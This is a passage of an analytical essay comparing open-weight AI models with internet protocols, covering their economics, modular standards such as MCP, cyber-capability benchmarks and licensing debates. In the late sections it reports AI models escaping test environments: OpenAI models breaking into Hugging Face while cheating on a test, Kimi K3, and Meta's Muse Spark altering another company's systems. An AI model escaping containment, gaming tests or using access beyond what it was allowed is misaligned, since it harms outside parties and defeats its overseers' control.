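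But customers can usually change the model as well. Dubach says in *AI Models Are the New Rebar* that this takes two lines of code, and in *I Tried Kimi K3 Inside Claude Code* he ran Moonshot's model inside Anthropic's programming tool. Switching is possible because the software around the models uses a common format for requests and replies. That format works as a protocol, and the model is one of the parts it connects.

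At best, switching models takes two lines of code. A company that has tested its products and tuned its instructions around one model has more to redo, and Dubach himself expects reliable workflows to keep their value as models become replaceable. Still, a company can abandon Qwen on its own, while a network that wants to abandon TCP/IP has to persuade every network it communicates with. The "default layer" that Ramaswamy and Perault fear China will supply therefore looks less permanent than they suggest.

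### Who pays for the next model

Volunteers can give their labour to an open-source project, but Artzi, who also works at Google DeepMind, points out that training a large model also takes expensive hardware and energy.

People argued publicly over who pays for these in July 2026, just after Moonshot announced Kimi K3. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures and a former White House official, wrote a long post about the model, which thezvi reprints. He argued that "open-weight models are inherently decelerationist" because they "deter further AI capex" (capital spending). When others pressed him, according to cloudmagazin (2026), he said he thought open models were about as good as closed ones for spreading AI but seriously slowed progress at the frontier.

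Ball's reasoning depends on how labs earn back their costs. In an essay that Willison (2026) quoted in June, he wrote that labs earn high margins on a new model for only a few months before competitors catch up. He called this a "narrow window that labs have to make their accounting work". A free model of similar quality shortens the window, so investors have less reason to fund the next training run. Ball thought one probable result was "full AI communism", in which the state provides AI as public infrastructure. He said that while he was in government, self-described accelerationists had lobbied him for a federal data centre costing at least $10 billion so that startups could train models and give them away.

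Peter Van Valkenburgh of Coin Center objected that nobody had called Linux communist. Ball answered that frontier AI, unlike ordinary software, needs enormous capital investment. Van Valkenburgh accepted this but said it was "not unprecedented". The internet had needed fibre, data centres, routers and undersea cables, he said, and its core protocols had stayed open. Profits moved to infrastructure, services and applications. He argued that if selling access to models can't pay for the next training run, companies that profit from something else may pay for it.

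The cables are a weaker precedent for open weights than they seem. Their owners connected only customers who paid. The protocols were free, but they had cost comparatively little to write. Open weights are expensive to produce and are still given away. The data centres that run the models are a better match for the cables, because their owners do charge. Stratechery's *Who's Afraid of Chinese Models?* points out that every answer costs money to generate, even when the weights are free.

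The second half of the reply, about profits elsewhere, is stronger. Moonshot sells subscriptions and access to its own service. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Scientific American that releasing the weights also lets a company short of chips spread its model through other firms' computers. It is unclear whether this business can fund frontier training. Mozilla reported in July that open models accounted for roughly a third of AI use but only 4% of the revenue. Writing on thezvi, Mowshowitz accepts that large companies give software away, as Google does with Android, but doubts that this makes financial sense at current levels of AI investment.

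Lambert, writing in Interconnects, takes a position between the two. He agrees with Ball that open models cut the labs' margins and will slow investment, though not by enough to sink OpenAI or Anthropic. But he thinks the slowdown is good for society because it gives people more time to solve hard problems and leaves less power with a few companies. So someone can accept Ball's economic argument and still favour open weights.

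Ball's "AI communism" also resembles the public funding behind the early internet, though on a far larger scale. NSFNET cost roughly $10 million a year, and Ball writes about data centres that cost $100 billion each.

Whoever pays to train a model also decides whether to release it. Alibaba long kept its largest models closed, then announced in July 2026 that its next one would have open weights. Interconnects attributes Chinese companies' original decision to release open weights mainly to practical needs such as adoption, attention and feedback, and those needs can change. A company can't take back copies people already have, which is some protection if it stops releasing new ones. But a model falls behind its competitors within months, whereas HTTP software written years ago still fetches pages.

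### Replaceable parts

Tim O'Reilly, who runs a technology publishing company, thinks the debate is too focused on weights. He calls them "just table stakes", the minimum needed to take part. In his view, a market stays open when people can easily replace one component with a better one.

O'Reilly's example is Apache, an open-source web server. In 1995 the press was asking whether Netscape or Microsoft would control the web, and both were packing features into their browsers and servers. Apache's developers kept their program small and gave it a clean way to accept extensions, so anyone could add a function without asking them or waiting for the next version. Within a few years it was by far the most popular web server. O'Reilly contrasts it with OpenOffice, whose code was also open but so tightly interconnected that it never attracted much of a community. Unix drew many contributors even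 under a proprietary AT&T licence because it was made of small tools that fitted together. Apache was free as well as modular, so its success doesn't prove that design mattered more than price, but the other two cases support him.

In AI, he sees the same approach in the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic created to connect models to tools and data. Suppose a company wants its AI assistant to read a calendar. The assistant's software requests a list of tools from the calendar's MCP server, which returns a description of each tool and the inputs it expects. The model picks a tool and requests Tuesday's appointments, the software passes the request to the server, and the server returns them. Connecting ten assistants to twenty tools could take 200 separate pieces of software without a shared standard, but it takes 30 with MCP, one for each assistant and each tool.

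MCP resembles HTTP in ways that model weights don't. It is a specification that anyone can implement, it becomes more useful as more people adopt it, and it works with both open and closed models. Anthropic has handed it to the Agentic AI Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation, a move O'Reilly considers "at least a partial guarantee of its independence". But MCP is incomplete. UC Today reports Mozilla's warning that no portable standard yet defines what an AI agent may do unattended.

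O'Reilly's own article gives a reason to keep caring about weights. Drew Breunig, a developer he interviewed, observes that each new frontier model has more of its behaviour trained into the weights and less set by instructions that customers can edit. If this continues, an open interface will let people choose among finished models but not change much about them. Breunig has started using the Chinese models GLM and Kimi because he finds them easier to direct. Addy Osmani, a colleague of O'Reilly's, replies that almost none of the people he works with alter weights, though they rewrite the software around the model all the time.

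Linux became good because outsiders' improvements go back into the shared version. Outsiders' improvements to open models don't, so the comparison with Linux that Meta's Mark Zuckerberg prefers fails on that point. A model's place in the system is more like that of Apache, which was one of several web servers behind a common interface. Website owners could replace it without their visitors noticing. But they also had its source code, and users of an open-weight model have no equivalent.

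The economics of model weights look more like those of Chromium, Google's open-source browser project. Nobel and colleagues note that Brave and Microsoft's Edge are repackaged versions of Chromium, which gives Google outsized influence over the web. But Microsoft has Chromium's full source code and could continue developing it alone. A company that builds on Kimi K3 can keep the version it has, but to get a newer one it must wait for Moonshot to release it, switch to another developer's model or pay to train its own.

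## Does the internet's history show that open models should not be licensed?

A company that has downloaded Kimi K3 can keep using it no matter what Moonshot decides later. The critics' safety objection begins with the fact that a criminal can do the same.

A protocol only moves data. TCP/IP will carry an attacker's commands to a hospital's server, but the attacker has to know which commands to send. A capable model can supply that knowledge and do some of the work itself. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests this ability on a simulated company network of about 20 machines, where a complete attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2, at only about $46 per attempt, got about as far as a closed Anthropic model released less than seven months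 earlier. GLM-5.2 stalled around step 11, and nobody was defending the network, so the test doesn't show that it could break into a well-guarded company.

The developer of a closed model can monitor its users, improve its safeguards, ban accounts and withdraw the model. The developer of an open-weight model gives up these options permanently, because users can remove the safeguards and pass on copies. NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) mentions that the French company Mistral published one model through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system designed so that no single party can control it.

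In a statement that Anthropic published in July 2026, the company's head, Dario Amodei, worries, for example, that capable models could help attackers quickly turn viruses into weapons, while a defence would take years even in the best case. He presents this as a question for testing before release, not as an established fact.

### How engineers repaired the internet

The early internet wasn't safe either. Its designers mostly knew and trusted each other, and they left out authentication, meaning any check that a sender is who they claim to be. The 1982 standard for sending email let senders put any return address on a message.

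On 2 November 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a worm, a program that copied itself from one machine to the next. It got in through flaws in two common Unix programs, weak passwords, and machines that accepted logins from neighbouring machines without a password. Copies piled up until the machines were too slow to use. The worm is usually estimated to have reached 6,000 machines, about a tenth of the internet, though that number was little more than a guess. Programmers at Berkeley and elsewhere analysed the worm and circulated fixes within a day or two. The Defense Department's research agency then paid for a permanent emergency team at Carnegie Mellon University.

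Email took much longer to repair. By the late 2000s, most of it was spam. By then, engineers had added ways for a receiving server to check whether a message came from the domain in its return address, but using them was voluntary. Google and Yahoo began requiring them from bulk senders in February 2024, 42 years after the email standard appeared. The repair also brought back gatekeepers, since a new mail server is of little use if the largest providers reject its messages.

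This record supports openness up to a point. Many people could read the faulty code and write fixes, and nobody needed approval to publish them. A licensing office in 1982 probably wouldn't have prevented spam, because its examiners would have had to foresee that a system for researchers would serve billions of people.

But the fixes worked because the owners of vulnerable machines wanted them. A server patch protects the person who installs it, while better safeguards in a model mostly protect other people from the person who runs it. A developer can publish a safer version of its weights, but someone who wants the old version for an attack has no reason to switch. The internet's early failures were also recoverable. Releasing first and repairing later makes sense when the worst result is a few lost days of work, but much less sense if Amodei is right about the biological risks.

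AI is also changing software repair. Uren (2026), in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, reports that the Linux project disclosed 442 security flaws in three days in July, probably found with AI tools. Finding flaws this way helps defenders, but AI can also help attackers. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes an October experiment with Firefox, whose developers publish security fixes in its open code before users receive the update. The open-weight model GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working attacks on six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Publishing a fix still helps other programmers, but attackers can now cheaply turn it into an attack before users receive the update.

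### What an open model adds

Supporters of open models reply that many dangerous things are already possible without them. They ask critics to apply the Stanford researchers' test of marginal risk, which counts only the danger that open models add.

Suppose criminals break into ten hospital networks a year using search engines and ordinary hacking tools, and two more by getting past the safeguards of a closed model. If releasing an open model raises the total from 12 to 13, its marginal risk is one break-in a year. A regulator should weigh that one break-in against the model's benefits, because the other 12 would happen anyway. NTIA adopted this test so that governments wouldn't restrict open models more tightly than alternatives that are just as risky.

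The test is sound, but it doesn't always favour openness. Suppose the next generation of models is far better at hacking. Safeguards on the closed models hold the total at 15, but an equally skilled open model raises it to 40. The marginal risk is now 25, almost all of it from the missing safeguards. NTIA acknowledges that closed models' safeguards fail too, but it found significantly fewer safeguards on open-weight models overall.

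The choice of baseline also matters. If regulators count every earlier open model as an existing tool, ten releases could together add ten break-ins without any of them looking dangerous, because each would add only one.

### Four months or seven

How much an open model adds depends partly on how far it trails the best closed ones. Epoch AI, a research group, combined many benchmarks into one index and put the average lag at four months for January to May 2026. For each day, it took the best open model then available and found the most recent date when the leading model was not significantly better. Under a stricter rule, which requires the open model to have the higher score, the lag is six months.

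AISI found in July that open models were four to seven months behind closed ones in hacking skills, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. Epoch AI's newest figure, from 16 October, is six to seven months. The two groups use different tests, so the later figure doesn't prove that the gap has widened again.

The true gap between open and closed models may be larger, because leading labs don't always release their best models and open models tend to do worse on tests their developers haven't seen. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, found that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. The US government's testing centre, CAISI, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model at hacking when it came out but still significantly weaker than the strongest closed American models.

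Both sides cite the short gap between closed and open models. Opponents of restrictions can argue that an open model adds little if closed models could do the same things four months earlier, and that an American ban would only delay equally capable open models because Chinese developers would carry on. AISI treats the gap as time for defenders to find and fix weaknesses with the best closed models before similar skill becomes available without the same safeguards. A shorter gap gives them less time. AISI's argument seems stronger for hacking because it considers who can stop misuse as well as what models can do, and safeguards on closed models do block some requests, including legitimate ones.

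In April 2026, two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen. If open models lagged by four to seven months, comparable ones would have arrived between August and November, though AISI warned that it couldn't predict from its results whether open developers would match those jumps.

### Defenders who can't wait for permission

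The industry letter that a16z signed in July 2026 argues that defenders need models as capable as the attackers'. The best evidence is Hugging Face's switch to GLM-5.2 after the break-in that month. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the closed models' safeguards couldn't tell an investigator from an attacker. The company used GLM-5.2 to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of the usual days, and no stolen passwords or attack data left its systems. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, told Fortune (2026) that open models allowed the work "without asking anyone's permission".

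That is permissionless innovation in its original sense, and it had obvious value. But Hugging Face itself wrote that the incident was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". It advised defenders to have a model vetted and ready before an attack. Closed developers could also solve part of the problem by loosening restrictions for approved defenders. According to Uren, Anthropic and OpenAI already give leading security firms access to advanced models, although a small company in the middle of an attack may not have that access.

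The reply gets weaker as models improve, because equal access to models doesn't let defenders move as fast as attackers. Papadatos, a critic quoted in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, points out that a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week and a hospital can't. Defenders also don't always need the most dangerous model. GLM-5.2 was well behind the frontier but good enough to read Hugging Face's logs.

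### Punishing the user

Andreessen Horowitz wants the law to govern harmful uses of AI, not its development. The Morris worm is a good precedent. A jury convicted Morris under a 1986 computer crime law, and he received probation, community service and a fine. Nobody proposed licensing the programmers who wrote the Unix programs he had exploited.

This approach works when investigators can find the culprit, when the threat of punishment deters people, and when society can absorb the damage in the meantime. More capable models make all three conditions harder to meet. When Hugging Face published its account, it didn't know which model had attacked it. The attackers turned out to be escaped OpenAI models that were trying to cheat on their test, and no criminal had misused them. Andreessen Horowitz could reasonably reply that OpenAI was the user in this case and should answer for the damage.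 But the damage happened during development, so a law that ignored development would not have covered the stage at which someone could have prevented it.

*US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) cites security researchers who found that Kimi K3, an open-weight model, also escaped its test environment, though it didn't break into anyone else's systems.

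### From licensing proposals to an exemption

Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, made the clearest American licensing proposal in September 2023. Their plan, which Congress never passed, would have required companies building sophisticated general-purpose models to register with an independent oversight body, and would have made their licences conditional on testing, risk management and incident reporting.

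California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would not have required a licence. If a model cost more than $100 million to train, its developer would have had to write a safety plan and be able to shut the model down. Developers of open models feared they couldn't comply, and legislators narrowed the shutdown duty to copies under the developer's control. Just Security describes an intense backlash over the bill's inclusion of open models. Newsom stated a different objection, that the bill covered only the largest models when smaller ones could be just as dangerous.

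In July 2024, after reading 332 public comments, NTIA concluded that the evidence was too weak either to justify restricting open weights or to rule out restrictions forever. It advised the government to monitor the risks, track the lag between closed and open models, and be ready to restrict access if the danger grew. This was a fair reading of the evidence at the time. NTIA also saw a weakness in its advice, since proof of a serious risk might arrive only after the model's release.

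The debate returned in 2026, mainly because of China. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reports that a government panel had approved adding the AI company DeepSeek and many other Chinese firms to the Entity List, which restricts American exports to the companies on it. The administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing. In July, after Moonshot announced Kimi K3, officials accused the company of copying American models through distillation, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions.

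Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reported that the two labs were warning Washington about powerful open models, and that critics such as the White House adviser David Sacks saw possible regulatory capture. In Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026), Amodei denied wanting a ban but asked for tighter chip controls, action against large-scale distillation, and mandatory safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

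The White House chose almost the reverse of what a16z had feared in 2023. Ramkumar (2026), in *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review*, reports that the framework completed in August exempts open models and asks only the makers of the most capable closed American models to submit them for testing before release. The testing is voluntary, but executives thought refusing would be risky. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls it a "de facto" licensing system and notes that the government still hadn't published the framework in October. The companies subject to it are the ones a16z accused of seeking licences to keep out startups.

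As of mid-October, the US government had not put Chinese open-weight developers on the Entity List over distillation and was relying on narrower measures such as procurement bans, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026). In November it restricted Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips. Moonshot then dropped a $150 million deal for chips in Indonesia, according to The Information's *China's Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips*. On 2 December, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models* (Dille, 2026) reported a new appeal from the Business Software Alliance. Beijing may also restrict its own companies, since Uren reports that it was considering export controls on new open-weight models.

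### Testing before release

MacCarthy opposes a ban but thinks the exemption makes no sense. Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 got onto the internet during a security test and altered another company's systems. Meta plans to release the next version's weights, and MacCarthy asks why that should exempt the new model from the tests the old one needed. It's hard to find a good answer, since Meta won't be able to withdraw the new model once its weights are public.

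The usual objection is that a ban on a model that failed its test would be impossible to enforce, because weights spread around the world in minutes. MacCarthy replies that most people get models from sites like Hugging Face or run them on rented servers, and American law can reach both. That is convincing for a model the size of Kimi K3, which few people could run at home. But Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough for consumer hardware match the performance of frontier models within about a year. Control over data centres would therefore only delay access to a given level of capability. MacCarthy also accepts that reaching foreign companies would require cooperation with China.

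Developers can also delay a release. Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks while approved security partners tested it, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. This gives defenders a head start and still ends in an open release. But two weeks is short. NTIA cites research suggesting that such studies need several weeks, months or sometimes years. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes tiers in which the results of a risk assessment determine how openly a developer may release a model.

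If a government can stop a release after a failed test, the test is a form of licensing, even if it applies to only a few models a year. Such a test might face a constitutional challenge in the United States. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) thinks it is unclear whether weights count as speech, but advises building free-speech protections into any licensing system.

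The internet's history includes precedents for both permissionless release and a narrow approval scheme. Under the FCC's registration scheme for modems, an engineer could measure whether a device stayed within the technical limits. AI has no equivalent test yet. *Beyond the Binary* found no commonly adopted standards for deciding when a developer should release an advanced model openly.
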